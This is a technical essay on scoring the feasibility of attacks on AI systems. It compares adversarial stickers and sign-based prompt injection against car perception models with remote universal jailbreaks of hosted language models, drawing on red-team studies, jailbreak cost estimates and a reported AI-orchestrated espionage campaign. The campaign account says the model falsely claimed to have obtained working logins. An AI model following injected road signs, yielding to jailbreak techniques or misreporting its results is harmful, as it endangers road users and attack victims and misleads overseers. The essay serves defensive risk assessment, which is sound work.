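Copies are only useful against cars that the pattern fools. In the study by Wang and colleagues, both patterns that beat one car model's stop sign recognition failed on the other car model that recognizes stop signs. *PHANTOM* (Shuvo and Hossain, 2025) suggests that some patterns could work more widely. It tested road markings designed to look like a solid object from the height of a car's camera. The markings were tuned on one detector and fooled four others, but only in simulation, and attacks that work on research models can fail on commercial cars, as FTE did. For now, the number of cars at risk from one file is better estimated by counting those that run the same perception software, which could still be a very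 large number for a popular model.

A sticker also keeps working after the attacker leaves, so thousands of cars may pass one altered sign on a busy road. They pass one at a time, though, and the sticker stays visible to anyone who might remove it.

An attack that uses a projector still requires someone to install it within sight of the target. Zhang and colleagues describe attacks that project images onto roads, vehicles or buildings, including one that projects in short bursts to avoid detection. Sun, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Crash*, put a screen on the back of a car ahead of the victim and changed the image in response to the victim's behaviour. In simulation they diverted the victim to a destination of their choice on 34 of 39 routes, and they also tested the method on a small model car. A changing image can evidently do more than a sticker, but this attack is harder to scale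 because the attacker has to stay in front of one victim for the whole journey.

A networked digital billboard would be a stronger case, because an attacker who controlled many of them could show a false sign in several cities at once. The attacker would first have to break into the operator's systems or get the image accepted as an advertisement, and a team that includes this path should rate that step too. Ma and colleagues name billboards as a possible carrier but don't test remote control of one.

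When cars exchange safety messages, one car's false perception might also affect cars that didn't see the phantom object themselves. In Shuvo and Hossain's simulated network, cars fooled by the road marking sent false emergency warnings to other cars. The extra messages raised the peak age of the safety information that cars held (how out of date it became at worst) by 68% to 89%.

### Signs that a model can read

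Some experimental driving systems use a *vision-language model*, which takes in images and text and answers in text. Such a model can read, so an attacker can try prompt injection through the camera by writing an instruction on a sign. This would make most of the steps above unnecessary, because the attacker would need no substitute model or optimization.

Results so far are mixed. In one example from *CHAI* (2025), someone held up a sign reading "Go Onward" in front of DriveLM, a research driving system running on GPT-4o. The system correctly decided to stop because pedestrians were crossing. The paper then studies which wordings, colors and positions make such signs work.

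*If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!* (2026) gave a model six camera views of edited street scenes and asked it for a driving plan. In one scene, the model treated an advertisement as an instruction and turned right. In another, the user told it to drive forward, and it did so despite a "Road Closed" sign. Training a model to ignore text in the scene would prevent the first error but make it worse at obeying real signs, so the model has to judge which text has authority on the road.

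Optimized patterns can also affect these models. *PhysPatch* (2025) asked models what a moving car should do next, with five options including braking and accelerating, and used a patch to push them toward the response to a stop sign. The patch succeeded 38.5% of the time on LLaVA-v1.6-13B, 37.4% on GPT-4o and 23.3% on QVQ-Plus. These rates measure answers to a multiple-choice question, not a car's braking. A team whose vehicle has no model that reads text can leave written instructions out of its rating, but it should record that assumption because a software update could add such a model.

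### Attacks outside research

Researchers staged all the attacks described above, apart from the knocked-over signs that Gilmer and colleagues mention. Owner tampering, by contrast, has already led to police cases. The lack of reports of people altering signs to fool cars is weak evidence that nobody does it.

An attack of this kind could easily go unrecorded. If a car misses a stop sign and the junction is empty, there is no crash to report. If there is a crash, investigators may mistake the attack for an ordinary detection error, since detectors also miss unaltered signs and the sticker may be gone by the time anyone looks. Khan and colleagues cite 617 automated-vehicle crashes reported to the US road safety agency between July 2021 and May 2024. Any attacks among them would be known only if someone had checked the scene for manipulation. Manufacturers may know more from the monitoring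 that UN Regulation No. 155 requires, but their reports aren't necessarily public.

There are also reasons to think that such attacks really are rare. The sticker is hard to design, it works on few cars, and an attacker who only wants to cause a crash has easier options. These reasons come from the experiments and from Gilmer and colleagues' argument, so a team can cite them without relying on the absence of incidents. If the rating mentions incidents, it should say that the team found no reports, rather than that no attacks have occurred, and state which sources the team searched and when, so that a reviewer can check the claim.

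## What a remote jailbreak requires

Case B has four steps. The attacker gets access to the model, discovers a universal jailbreak, reuses it on one request after another, and uses the answers to carry out a cyberattack. Most of the published evidence concerns discovery, so a team that relies on it can easily mistake a rating of that step for a rating of the whole path.

### Access

A jailbreaker needs an account and a way to send text. In *AI Security Leaderboard*, a study by the nonprofit FAR.AI, Timm, Struppek and colleagues (2026) used little more than this. They sent each attack as a message through the API, the interface through which customers' programs use a model, and sometimes added scripted follow-up messages.

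Account permissions vary by developer. OpenAI's safety documentation for its GPT-5.6 models describes extra blocks on large-scale vulnerability research and on exploits that chain several weaknesses together. Security professionals who verify their identity can apply for fewer restrictions, though OpenAI still monitors them and blocks the most dangerous requests. The attacker in Case B can therefore try to jailbreak the default version or pass the identity check under false pretenses. The second option is a separate attack path because it requires forged or stolen credentials rather than skill with prompts.

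An attacker who tries thousands of prompts may also need several accounts, because OpenAI reviews accounts that reach certain risk thresholds and may restrict or ban them. The published cost estimates don't include this expense.

### How long experts need

The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body, has run the longest series of tests. It has examined more than 30 models since 2023 and found a universal jailbreak for every system whose safeguards it tested. Its *Frontier AI Trends Report* (December 2025) compares two models released six months apart. An expert jailbroke the first in 10 minutes with a publicly known method. The second took more than 7 hours and required a new method. AISI expects a novice would need far longer.

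Both tests concerned biological misuse, one of the areas that developers defend best. In the talk *State of Jailbreaks*, Davies, who heads AISI's red team (the staff who play the attacker), puts the time needed at about 5 hours for biological misuse and 10 minutes for other harmful content. Case B is about cyberattacks, so the 7-hour figure does not apply to it. The comparison also does not show that every newer model is harder to break. AISI found almost no relation between a model's general capability and its resistance to attack, and attributes the differences mainly to how much work each developer puts into safeguards.

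The newest results concern cyber misuse. According to The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests*, AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for OpenAI's GPT-5.5. It worked on every malicious cyber request in the test, including multi-step tasks the model carries out by itself. OpenAI then updated its safeguards, but a configuration problem kept AISI from checking the final version.

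AISI later tested GPT-5.6 in several rounds before its release in July 2026, and OpenAI made repairs between rounds. AISI found universal cyber jailbreaks in every round, often within hours. Some let the model complete long tasks such as finding vulnerabilities and developing exploits. OpenAI worked to reproduce and fix the specific jailbreaks AISI reported, but AISI expects further testing to find similar ones.

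An equally skilled outsider would probably need longer than these times. For GPT-5.6, AISI's testers had gray-box access. They could read the safety monitor's reasoning and the exact wording of the policy it enforced, and could see immediately how the classifiers had labeled each message. A tester who knows which safeguard stopped a prompt can work on that one next, but a customer has black-box access and sees only that the attempt failed.

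Measures of expert time also leave out preparation. The Star's *Inside the British lab hunting for dangers lurking in AI*, a New York Times report from May 2026, describes four AISI experts trying to get a chatbot to give them instructions for making anthrax. When it refused, they used a custom algorithm to send it thousands of automated prompts until it complied. An attacker who wants to work as fast as AISI would need similar software and the experience to use it.

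### Known techniques on four models

Timm and colleagues measured how far an attacker can get by recombining known techniques. They assembled 67 building blocks, most adapted from research papers, code repositories and online forums. Of these, 23 carry the harmful request, for example inside a document with gaps to fill. Another 21 add context to the request, such as a persona or a false claim of authority. A further 17 change its form by encoding the text or turning it into an image, and the remaining 6 are follow-up messages. The blocks can be combined in more than 100 million valid ways.

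The team tested 1,000 random combinations, plus 500 that an experienced red-teamer built from blocks that tend to work. It fixed every attack in advance, so none could adapt to a model's replies. The main comparison covered the leading models of four companies: Grok 4.5 from SpaceXAI, Gemini 3.1 Pro from Google DeepMind, Claude Fable 5 from Anthropic and GPT-5.6 Sol from OpenAI.

The test set had 360 harmful requests, 72 each on chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear, explosive, and cyber threats. To save money, the team tested in three stages. A combination first had to work on 4 of 8 requests in a domain, then on 12 of 24 new ones, and finally on at least 54 of the domain's full 72. The team counted a combination as a universal jailbreak if it reached this last threshold, 75%, in at least one domain.

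| Model | Universal jailbreaks among 1,000 random combinations | Universal jailbreaks among 500 expert combinations | Average cost per universal jailbreak, random search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grok 4.5 | 63 | 385 | $58 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 18 | 231 | $278 |
| Claude Fable 5 | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0 | 0 | None found; estimated at over $14,000 |

Expertise made a large difference on the two weaker models. About 6% of the random combinations were universal on Grok 4.5, compared with 77% of the expert ones, although the red-teamer hadn't tuned the expert combinations to any particular model. Someone with the red-teamer's experience would probably succeed on Grok 4.5 within a few tries.

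The counts are more likely too low than too high. Three automated graders scored each response, and the team compared the graders' verdicts with human labels on 600 responses. The graders missed 23.6% of the jailbreaks and wrongly counted 2.3% of the failures as successes. For cyber requests, they missed 11.4% of the jailbreaks and had no false alarms.

The zeros for GPT-5.6 Sol are compatible with AISI's results because attackers had different means in the two tests. AISI's experts could invent methods, react to each refusal and see inside the safeguards, while Timm and colleagues deliberately left out attacks that adapt to the target. A team rating GPT-5.6 can use the FAR.AI result as evidence that recombining public techniques isn't enough, but not as evidence that no universal jailbreak exists, because AISI found several.

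These ratings also become outdated quickly. When Grok 4.5 replaced Grok 4.3, the biological jailbreaks in the expert set disappeared, but the other four domains had at least as many as before. FAR.AI plans to update its public leaderboard with each major release. The July results don't cover later models such as GPT-6 Astra or Claude Fable 5.1, and applying them to any successor would require a new test.

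### What the dollar figures measure

The $58 for Grok 4.5 is the amount spent on queries divided by the number of universal jailbreaks found. The random search found 63, so it cost roughly $3,650 in total. FAR.AI's summary, *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* (2026), reports a cost per jailbreak of $24 for the cyber domain alone.

An attacker needs only one jailbreak, though, and has to be sure that it works reliably. Timm and colleagues therefore made a second estimate, for someone who tries each combination on 8 requests, drops it if fewer than 4 succeed, and tests the survivors on 103 requests in total. The expected cost is

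$$c \times (8 + 95s) \times m \times r$$

Here $c$ is the average price of a query, $s$ is the share of combinations that survive the first 8 requests, $m$ is the number of combinations the attacker expects to work through, and $r$ is a correction for near-duplicates. If 10% survive, the attacker sends an average of 17.5 queries per combination instead of 103. The correction is needed because ten working combinations are harder to find when they are variants of one idea, and so clustered together, than when they are unrelated.

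On this estimate, a universal cyber jailbreak costs $206 for Grok 4.5 and $581 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. An attacker who skips the quick check and runs the full test on every combination would pay $954 for Grok 4.5 and about $6,200 for Gemini 3.1 Pro. So $24, $206 and $954 are all cost figures for Grok 4.5 in the cyber domain, and anyone who cites one of them in a rating should state which calculation it comes from. The order of the models stays the same under all the settings Timm and colleagues tried.

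The estimates cover only queries. They assume the attacker already has FAR.AI's toolkit, which includes the building blocks, the software that combines them, the test requests and the automated graders. They leave out the attacker's time, and they aren't market prices for jailbreaks. FAR.AI says a person could find the building blocks of some successful attacks in about 15 minutes, but that person would still have to assemble and test them. A follower who receives a finished jailbreak avoids the search.

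The $14,000 figure needs more caution because the search behind it found no successes. Timm and colleagues assumed that the pool would contain three working combinations on average, since such a pool would still yield none about 5% of the time, and calculated the cost from that assumption. The true cost could be much higher, and this kind of search might never succeed. Random search also found no universal jailbreak for biological requests on Grok 4.5 or Gemini 3.1 Pro, and both receive the same lower bound in that domain. The figure evidently depends on how many combinations the team tried, as well as on the strength of the safeguards. It also doesn't measure the cost to an attacker with a better method than random search.

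### Automated discovery

A program can do some of the adapting that Timm and colleagues excluded. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) used open-weight models with their refusals removed to attack three Anthropic models, using 7,826 harmful requests. In the strongest method, a tree search, the attacking model writes several versions of a prompt, reads the target's replies, drops the weak versions and develops the promising ones. Franco counted an attack as successful only if at least four of five judge models rated the reply harmful.

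The tree search succeeded on 8.5% of requests to Claude Opus 4.8, 5.0% to Fable 5 and 8.8% to Fable 5.1. Fixed disguises, such as encodings and standard role-play templates, worked in fewer than 0.2% of about 47,000 attempts on each of Opus 4.8 and Fable 5. Franco didn't try them on Fable 5.1. FAR.AI also failed to break Fable 5 with fixed attacks. The adaptive attacks needed no human expert, and most successes came on the first attempt or first revision.

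For cyber requests, the tree search succeeded 11.4% of the time on Opus 4.8, but 0.6% on Fable 5 and 1.1% on Fable 5.1. Each request had its own search, so these rates don't show that the program found a universal jailbreak. The requests also went through an API gateway, and Franco notes that additional filters and monitoring in a finished product would lower the rates.

A newer model wasn't always safer. Across the two methods that Franco used on all three models, the success rate fell from 5.8% on Opus 4.8 to 2.7% on Fable 5, then rose to 8.2% on Fable 5.1. Part of the rise may come from the newer attacking model that Franco used in the later round. Another part comes from Fable 5 returning no text to 44% of the attempts. Among attempts that got a reply, the tree search succeeded at similar rates on all three models, between 9.7% and 12.1%. The rate across all attempts is more relevant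 to a feasibility rating, because an attacker who gets no reply has failed, whatever the reason.

Automating the search for universal jailbreaks is harder but possible. In February 2026, the UK AI Security Institute announced a technique that generates them against the best-defended systems. Timm and colleagues left out adaptive methods like this one because running them across thousands of combinations would take too many resources.

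OpenAI spent more than 700,000 GPU hours searching for universal jailbreaks in GPT-5.6 before release. It tested the best one on CyberGym, a set of cybersecurity tasks that can take the model hundreds of steps. With the safeguards' blocking switched off, the jailbroken model solved 83.0% of the tasks, compared with 83.6% without a jailbreak. With blocking on, the jailbroken model solved 10.0%, and after further repairs it solved none.

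Few attackers could pay for a search of that size. But AISI's experts found jailbreaks for the same family of models within hours, so the amount of computing is a poor measure of what an attacker needs to find one. Skill and feedback from the safeguards seem to matter more, and OpenAI gave AISI that feedback.

### Copying and sharing

Anyone can copy a jailbreak as text and share it online. For *"Do Anything Now"* (2024), Shen and colleagues collected 1,405 jailbreak prompts that people had shared on Reddit, Discord, prompt-collecting websites and elsewhere between December 2022 and December 2023. The title comes from a popular prompt that told ChatGPT to play a character without restrictions. Some users kept improving their prompts for more than 100 days, and one highly effective prompt stayed online for over 240 days.

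Exact copies of published jailbreak prompts are now less reliable. Timm and colleagues expected widely shared prompts to work poorly because developers patch them, so they adapted most of their building blocks instead of copying them. They found that the underlying mechanism still works in a newly written prompt. A follower who only pastes text depends on the developer not having seen it yet, while one who understands the mechanism can rebuild it. These followers need different amounts of skill, so raters should state which one they assume. AISI's success with a public method in 10 minutes shows that developers don't patch every such method.

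An online claim is weak evidence that a jailbreak works. SecurityWeek's *Anthropic Disputes Fable 5 AI Jailbreak* reports that a hacker claimed to have jailbroken Fable 5 shortly after its launch, and that Anthropic denied the claim. Such disputes are hard to settle when the two sides mean different things by a jailbreak. Someone may claim a jailbreak on social media after getting one harmful answer, but Case B requires a method that works on most requests in its domain. Before treating a public claim as evidence of feasibility, a team should test the method on a range of requests, much as FAR.AI did with its combinations.

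Some jailbreaks also work across models from different companies. Timm and colleagues ran the same 500 expert combinations on every model. Of these, 385 were universal on Grok 4.5 and 231 on Gemini 3.1 Pro, so at least 116 were universal on both, though possibly in different domains. None was universal on Fable 5 or GPT-5.6 Sol. So an attack that works on one weakly defended model is a good candidate for another, but it may not work on a well-defended one.

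Even models from the same company can have different weak points. In Franco's tests, 21.9% of attacks asking for help with exploit development succeeded on Opus 4.8, and none did on either Fable model. Fable 5.1 did worst on requests about psychological manipulation, where 45.6% of attacks succeeded. Wang and colleagues' successful stickers were similarly specific to one car model.

A jailbreak is easier to copy than a sticker, but it can stop working sooner. Sharing it widely makes the developer more likely to notice it, so an attacker who wants to keep using it has a reason not to post it.

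### From answers to a cyberattack

In OpenAI's threat model, useful help with a cyberattack takes dozens to hundreds of exchanges in which the model acts, receives the result and continues. If every exchange needed its own jailbreak, the attacker would get worse results and need far more resources. OpenAI therefore concentrates on universal jailbreaks.

A jailbreak with a lower success rate produces more failed requests, each of which the developer may notice through monitoring. As a simplified example, suppose an attack takes 100 successful requests and each retry of a failed request has the same independent chance of success. A jailbreak that works 75% of the time needs about 133 attempts, 33 of which fail, while one that works 10% of the time needs about 1,000, 900 of which fail. In practice, a request that failed once may keep failing, so even a jailbreak that meets FAR.AI's 75% threshold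 could leave the attacker unable to complete an essential step.

FAR.AI's tests can't settle this, because they scored answers in a chat and didn't let the models act. The tests also checked whether answers were specific and relevant, but not whether they were correct. Earlier research found that jailbroken models give worse answers than they could, an effect called the "jailbreak tax". If the tax were large, an attacker might get past the safeguards and still receive poor help. Timm and colleagues cite newer work in which the tax disappears as models become more capable. The GPT-5.6 results are consistent with this, since OpenAI's best jailbreak lowered the model's CyberGym score by less than one percentage point, and AISI's jailbreaks also appeared to preserve its abilities.

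The attacker still has to find a target, get into it and avoid detection. OpenAI judges that the skills, money and equipment of existing groups still limit them in the most serious scenarios, such as an intrusion into international banking systems. It is also concerned about moderately skilled people who use a model to attack many poorly defended systems at once. Case B should name the kind of target, because a jailbreak that is enough to attack an unpatched small-business server may help little against a bank.

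### Documented misuse

Reports of criminals, terrorists and states using AI models are now common, but few establish that a jailbreak was necessary. Timm and colleagues cite cases in which lone attackers used AI to plan shootings and bombings, a terrorist group used it in its operations, and a state used it to carry out cyberattacks, but they don't separate jailbreaks from ordinary use. The distinction matters because AISI found that models answer some malicious requests without a jailbreak, and such cases don't show how hard the safeguards are to beat.

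The state cyberattack does involve a jailbreak. In *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), Anthropic attributed the attack to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group used Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, against about 30 organizations and broke into a few of them. The operators split the work into tasks that looked harmless on their own and told the model it was doing defensive testing for a security company. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80% to 90% of the work. It also made mistakes, such as claiming to have obtained login details that didn't work.

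This campaign went through all four steps of Case B, so the path is no longer hypothetical. The attackers were a well-resourced group that had built its own software around the model, so their success is weak evidence of what a novice could do. A real security tester might have sent many of the same instructions.

Anthropic found the campaign by monitoring its own service. Outsiders can't see a hosted model's conversations, and a victim may never learn that an AI model helped the intruder, so the public learns of such cases mostly when developers detect and choose to publish them. A team working for the developer can search the company's abuse records and should learn more from them than from counting press reports.

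## Rating how feasible each attack is

A team must use the evidence about stickers and jailbreaks to rate the feasibility of each attack as very low, low, medium or high. ISO/SAE 21434 lets the team choose its method and gives three examples, based on the attack vector, a formula for exploitability, or attack potential. The ratings of Case A and Case B below are illustrations, not results from a manufacturer or developer. Another team could defend different ratings, and a small difference in interpretation can change the result by two or three levels.

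### Attack vector

The attack-vector method considers only how close the attacker has to be. A team rates feasibility as high for an attack over a network, medium for adjacent access, low for local access and very low for physical access. In Case B, the attacker sends requests over the internet, so the team rates its feasibility as high, however strong the safeguards are.

The sticker in Case A doesn't fit any of the four categories in the Common Vulnerability Scoring System (CVSS), which security teams use to score software flaws. *CVSS v3.1 Base Score Calculator* defines network and adjacent attacks by the target's network stack, the software that handles its communications. An adjacent attacker has to share something like a Bluetooth connection or a local network with the target, but the person who altered the sign shares neither with the camera that sees it. Local access usually means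 working on the machine itself or getting its user to open a file. Physical access means touching the vulnerable component, but this attacker touches only the sign.

"Adjacent" is probably the closest match for the sticker, because the attacker has to be near the car's route but not at the car. That makes feasibility medium. A team that takes "physical" to mean that the attacker must be there in person will rate it very low. *Risk Assessment Graphs* (Unger, Arzoglou and colleagues, 2023) reproduces the standard's example grid for combining feasibility with impact. If the impact is severe, the sticker gets a risk value of 4 as an adjacent attack and 2 as a physical one.

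### CVSS exploitability

The CVSS method takes three more properties into account and multiplies four weights:

$$E = 8.22 \times V \times C \times P \times U$$

| Metric | Weights in CVSS 3.1 |
|---|---|
| $V$, attack vector | Network 0.85, adjacent 0.62, local 0.55, physical 0.20 |
| $C$, attack complexity | Low 0.77, high 0.44 |
| $P$, privileges the attacker must already have | None 0.85, low 0.62, high 0.27 |
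| $U$, action by someone other than the attacker | None 0.85, required 0.62 |

A higher $E$ means an easier attack, and scores range from 0.12 to 3.89. The standard's example divides this range into four nearly equal feasibility bands: very low up to 1.05, low up to 1.99, medium up to 2.95, and high above that. A reviewer who recalculates a score should check which weights the team used. Abouelnaga and Jakobs give 0.75 as the largest vector weight, but only 0.85 produces the maximum of 3.89 that Breier and Hou report. CVSS 4.0 dropped this formula, but *ACTISM* (2024), an automotive risk method, stays with version 3.1 because that version is more widely used.

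For the sticker, suppose the vector is adjacent, the complexity is high because the pattern has to suit the target's software, and the attacker needs no privileges or help. For the jailbreak, suppose the vector is network, the complexity is high, and an account counts as low privileges. The scores are

$$E_A = 8.22 \times 0.62 \times 0.44 \times 0.85 \times 0.85 = 1.62$$

$$E_B = 8.22 \times 0.85 \times 0.44 \times 0.62 \times 0.85 = 1.62$$

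Both attacks have a low feasibility rating. Their scores are equal because "adjacent" and "low privileges" happen to have the same weight, as do "network" and "no privileges". Equal scores therefore don't show that the two attacks take equal effort.

How to score the account requirement is also open to dispute. Sending a request requires an account, which suggests low privileges, but anyone can buy one. *Privileges Required*, a definition from the CERT Coordination Center (CERT/CC), a US group that handles vulnerability reports, says that accounts people can set up for themselves generally don't count as a privilege requirement, provided attackers can grant themselves the privileges as part of the attack. Buying an ordinary account seems to meet that condition, so $P$ should be "none", which raises the jailbreak's score to 2.22, or medium. An account that requires an identity check, such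 as those OpenAI gives to verified security professionals, is a better candidate for "low".

| Illustrative attack | $E$ | Rating |
|---|---|---|
| Sticker, treated as physical | 0.52 | Very low |
| Sticker, treated as adjacent | 1.62 | Low |
| Jailbreak, account counts as a privilege | 1.62 | Low |
| Jailbreak, account doesn't count | 2.22 | Medium |
| Jailbreak with a public method that works at once, account doesn't count | 3.89 | High |

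The last row differs from the one above only in complexity, which is low instead of high. Complexity is the only term in the formula that can reflect the strength of a model's safeguards. It has just two values, so it is "high" both for a model that experts need an afternoon to jailbreak and for one that takes them a year.

### Attack potential

The attack-potential method measures effort more directly. A team assigns points for five factors and adds them up, so a higher total means lower feasibility. Elapsed time covers finding the weakness as well as developing and carrying out the attack. Expertise is the attacker's skill, and knowledge is how closely the manufacturer guards the information the attacker needs. The other two factors are the window of opportunity and the equipment. Breier and Hou and Unger and colleagues give the same example values:

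| Factor | Levels and points |
|---|---|
| Elapsed time | Up to 1 day 0, up to 1 week 1, up to 1 month 4, up to 6 months 17, longer 19 |
| Specialist expertise | Layman 0, proficient 3, expert 6, multiple experts 8 |
| Knowledge of the item | Public 0, restricted 3, confidential 7, strictly confidential 11 |
| Window of opportunity | Unlimited 0, easy 1, moderate 4, difficult 10 |
| Equipment | Standard 0, specialized 4, bespoke 7, multiple bespoke 9 |
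| **Rating by total** | **0–13 high, 14–19 medium, 20–24 low, 25 or more very low** |

Some teams use the time scale from EVITA, an earlier research project on vehicle security. As Abouelnaga and Jakobs describe it, this scale gives 10 points rather than 17 for up to six months. The 7-point difference is larger than the whole medium band, so raters should state which scale they use.

In Case A, the first attacker is an expert who adapts a published method within a month, works from public information, and can easily reach a sign on a public road. A powerful graphics card counts as standard equipment, as in the European guidance for testing smart cards. A follower prints the finished file and puts it up. In Case B, the first attacker has unlimited access through an account and is either one expert who needs up to a day or several experts who need up to a month.

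| Illustrative attacker | Time | Expertise | Knowledge | Window | Equipment | Total | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Case A, first attacker | 4 | 6 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 11 | High |
| Case A, follower | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | High |
| Case B, one expert, one day | 0 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 6 | High |
| Case B, several experts, one month | 4 | 8 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 12 | High |
| Case B, follower | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | High |

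Every row gets a high feasibility rating. The rating would stay high even if a developer improved its safeguards until a jailbreak took a team of experts a month instead of one expert an afternoon. The difference between the times AISI measured, 10 minutes and 7 hours, doesn't even affect the score, because both fall within a day and add no points.

The scale then jumps at one month. If several experts need five weeks instead of four, the time factor rises from 4 points to 17 and the total from 12 to 25, so the rating drops from high to very low, skipping the two levels between. A team close to that boundary can switch between these ratings by changing its estimate by a few days, so a reviewer should ask for evidence for any estimate over a month.

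Points for knowledge should reflect what the attack requires, not what the testers had. AISI's testers could read the safety monitor's reasoning for GPT-5.6. If a team scored that as confidential knowledge, it would add 7 points, and several experts working for a day would total 15, a medium rating. But an outsider without this information might still succeed by spending longer, and the team has to score that path too because it rates a threat by its easiest path.

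Röttgermann, Blossey and Schülting write *A pragmatic Approach to apply HEAVENS Threat-Level for Attack Feasibility Determination* as assessors who check companies against the standard. They note that the band for "high" is almost twice as wide as the others, and that the three example methods would hardly ever produce the same ratings, even though all three comply with the standard. For example, the sticker attack can be rated medium by attack vector, low by CVSS and high by attack potential.

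### What counts as the window of opportunity

The table above gives the sticker 1 point for its window of opportunity because someone needs only a few minutes beside a public road. Another analyst could call the window moderate because the sticker has to stay up for days until a suitable car passes. A third could call it difficult because another road user must be in the junction at the wrong moment. These readings bring the first attacker's total to 11, 14 or 20, so the attack's feasibility could be rated high, medium or low.

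The window of opportunity is just as uncertain for a jailbreak. An account holder can send requests at any time, which suggests an unlimited window, but the developer may close the account after a few suspicious ones. If the team rates the window as difficult for that reason, the score for the month-long search by several experts rises from 12 points to 22, and its feasibility rating drops from high to low.

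Practitioners have run into this problem with ordinary vehicle attacks. *A supplier's perspective on threat analysis and risk assessment* (Greiner, Massierer and colleagues, 2022) draws on the first months of applying the standard at a parts supplier. According to Breier and Hou, the paper found that attack-potential ratings were inconsistent and often unrealistic, and that analysts understood the window of opportunity in very different ways. In *WOLVES*, Kamtam, Lu and colleagues object that the window-of-opportunity factor doesn't distinguish remote from physical attacks, and they estimate it by simulation instead of expert judgment.

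EVITA's definition is more concrete. It depends on how long the attacker needs access and how many targets they must reach, with limits at 10 and 100 targets. Counting targets reduces guesswork, but a team still has to decide what counts as a target when the attack goes through user accounts.

### How one physical attack gets all four ratings

Breier and Hou examined how the three methods treat physical attacks on a car's electronics. The attack-vector method rates these attacks very low by definition. The CVSS method also always rates them very low, because the physical vector has a weight of 0.20 and the other three weights multiply to at most 0.556. The exploitability score $E$ therefore can't exceed $8.22 \times 0.20 \times 0.556 = 0.91$, which is below the limit of 1.05 for "very low". Both methods give the same rating to reading a key through a debug port open to anyone and extracting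 one from a well-protected chip.

Attack potential has no such cap, but its result depends heavily on who the attacker is and what others have already published. Breier and Hou scored several attacks on chips without specific countermeasures:

| Attack | First attacker, unlimited access | Follower who owns the car | Follower in a workshop | Follower without permission |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read memory through an open debug port | 4, high | 3, high | 7, high | 13, high |
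| Disturb the power supply during an access check | 14, medium | 8, high | 12, high | 18, medium |
| Fire an electromagnetic pulse during a startup or update check | 27, very low | 11, high | 15, medium | 21, low |

The electromagnetic attack gets all four ratings across the columns, although the chip is the same in each. If its impact is major, the risk value ranges from 1 to 4. Breier and Hou derived the points from published attacks and acknowledge that other analysts might choose different levels. But the largest gap, between 27 and 11, is wide enough that some disagreement about individual factors would not eliminate it.

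They recommend rating how feasible the attack is for a follower, who reuses the original attacker's work, unless evidence shows that each new unit requires the original research again. Vehicles can stay in service for well over a decade, so instructions and extracted secrets have plenty of time to spread.

Breier and Hou also give no credit for a protection until someone has shown that it works. In one of their examples, an attacker measures a chip's power use to recover its keys. With a supplier's test summary, the attack gets 27 points, a very low feasibility rating and a risk value of 2. Without the summary, it gets 8 points, a high rating and a risk value of 5. A statement that the chip contains countermeasures isn't enough, because it doesn't show how strong they are.

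This rule also works well for hosted models. Classifiers should earn points only for the version that testers examined, and a developer's statement that it has them should earn none. For example, AISI could not check the final safeguards on GPT-5.5, so a team following the rule would give no credit for the last update to them.

The case for always rating the follower is weaker for a hosted model than for a car. A car maker may be unable to fix a chip it has already sold, but a developer can block a jailbreak for every user at once, so last month's method may no longer work. But attackers don't have to start over after a fix if similar jailbreaks remain, as AISI expects for GPT-5.6. It seems reasonable to rate the follower whenever a working method is known for the current version, or when nobody has tested that version.

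### Checking for an easier attack

A team can sometimes leave a sophisticated attack out of the risk calculation because a simpler one does the same harm. Breier and Hou say that one attack path *dominates* another if it can cause at least the same damage scenarios and requires no more of any of the five factors. The dominated path can't raise the risk while the other remains possible.

In Case A, putting a bag over the stop sign is a better option for the attacker than designing a sticker, because it can do the same damage without an expert or a month of work. This comparison leaves out the sticker's one advantage, that people are less likely to notice it.

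A similar check applies to Case B. Someone who wants help with a cyberattack could use an open-weight model with its refusals removed instead of jailbreaking a hosted one. That path dominates only if the open-weight model is capable enough to help cause the same damage.

### Scoring discovery and reuse separately

Smart-card evaluators had to distinguish first attackers from followers before car makers did. The Joint Interpretation Library's *Application of Attack Potential to Smartcards and Similar Devices* (2024) tells them to score each attack in two parts. *Identification* is the effort to create the attack and show that it works. *Exploitation* is the effort to repeat it on another card using the instructions from the first part. The document separates the two because organizations that rely on a certified card need to know how much effort an attack takes once someone has put a script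 for it online.

Evaluators assume that a different person carries out the second part and knows everything the first attacker learned. The library calls this a worst case, since rival criminal groups may not share a profitable method. If the first attacker extracts a master key that all cards share, reusing it generally scores zero points. A universal jailbreak is similar because one method works for many requests, but a developer can block a jailbreak more easily than a card issuer can replace a key in millions of cards.

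The European version, *Application of attack potential to smartcards and similar devices* (2025) from ENISA, the EU's cybersecurity agency, has separate point scales for the two parts. It also replaces the window of opportunity with the number of cards the attacker needs. An attacker may need many because the attack works only some of the time or destroys cards. *FIDO L1+ Application of Attack Potential* (2021), from the FIDO Alliance, an industry group that develops login standards, makes the same split for software.

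On ENISA's scale, a jailbreak that one expert finds within a day would score 7 for discovery, with 1 point for time, 5 for expertise and 1 for standard equipment. Reuse by a layman within an hour would score 2, all for equipment. If several experts took up to a month to find the jailbreak, discovery would score 11, and reuse would still score 2.

ENISA then adds the two parts, for totals of 9 and 13. Both are below 16, the minimum for a card to count as resistant even to attackers with basic potential, so the total does not separate the two jailbreaks, and neither does the car scale. The separate scores are more useful because they show that better safeguards made discovery harder but left reuse as easy as before.

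### Why effort resists a single number

The points table puts different kinds of effort on a single scale. The difference between a layman and an expert is 6 points, and the difference between a day and a month is 4. Both figures are conventions for comparing expertise and time, which have no common unit, and neither comes from a measurement.

Schröder and Breier (2024), in *RMF*, tried to measure an attacker's effort instead of estimating it. In their case study, they trained a small neural network on German road signs and then poisoned half of the training images, so the network learned to confuse the signs. Its accuracy fell from 94% to 6%. They recorded 21 steps for the attacker, 1,037 seconds of training and attack time, 9% of a processor's capacity, and about 8 gigabytes of graphics memory.

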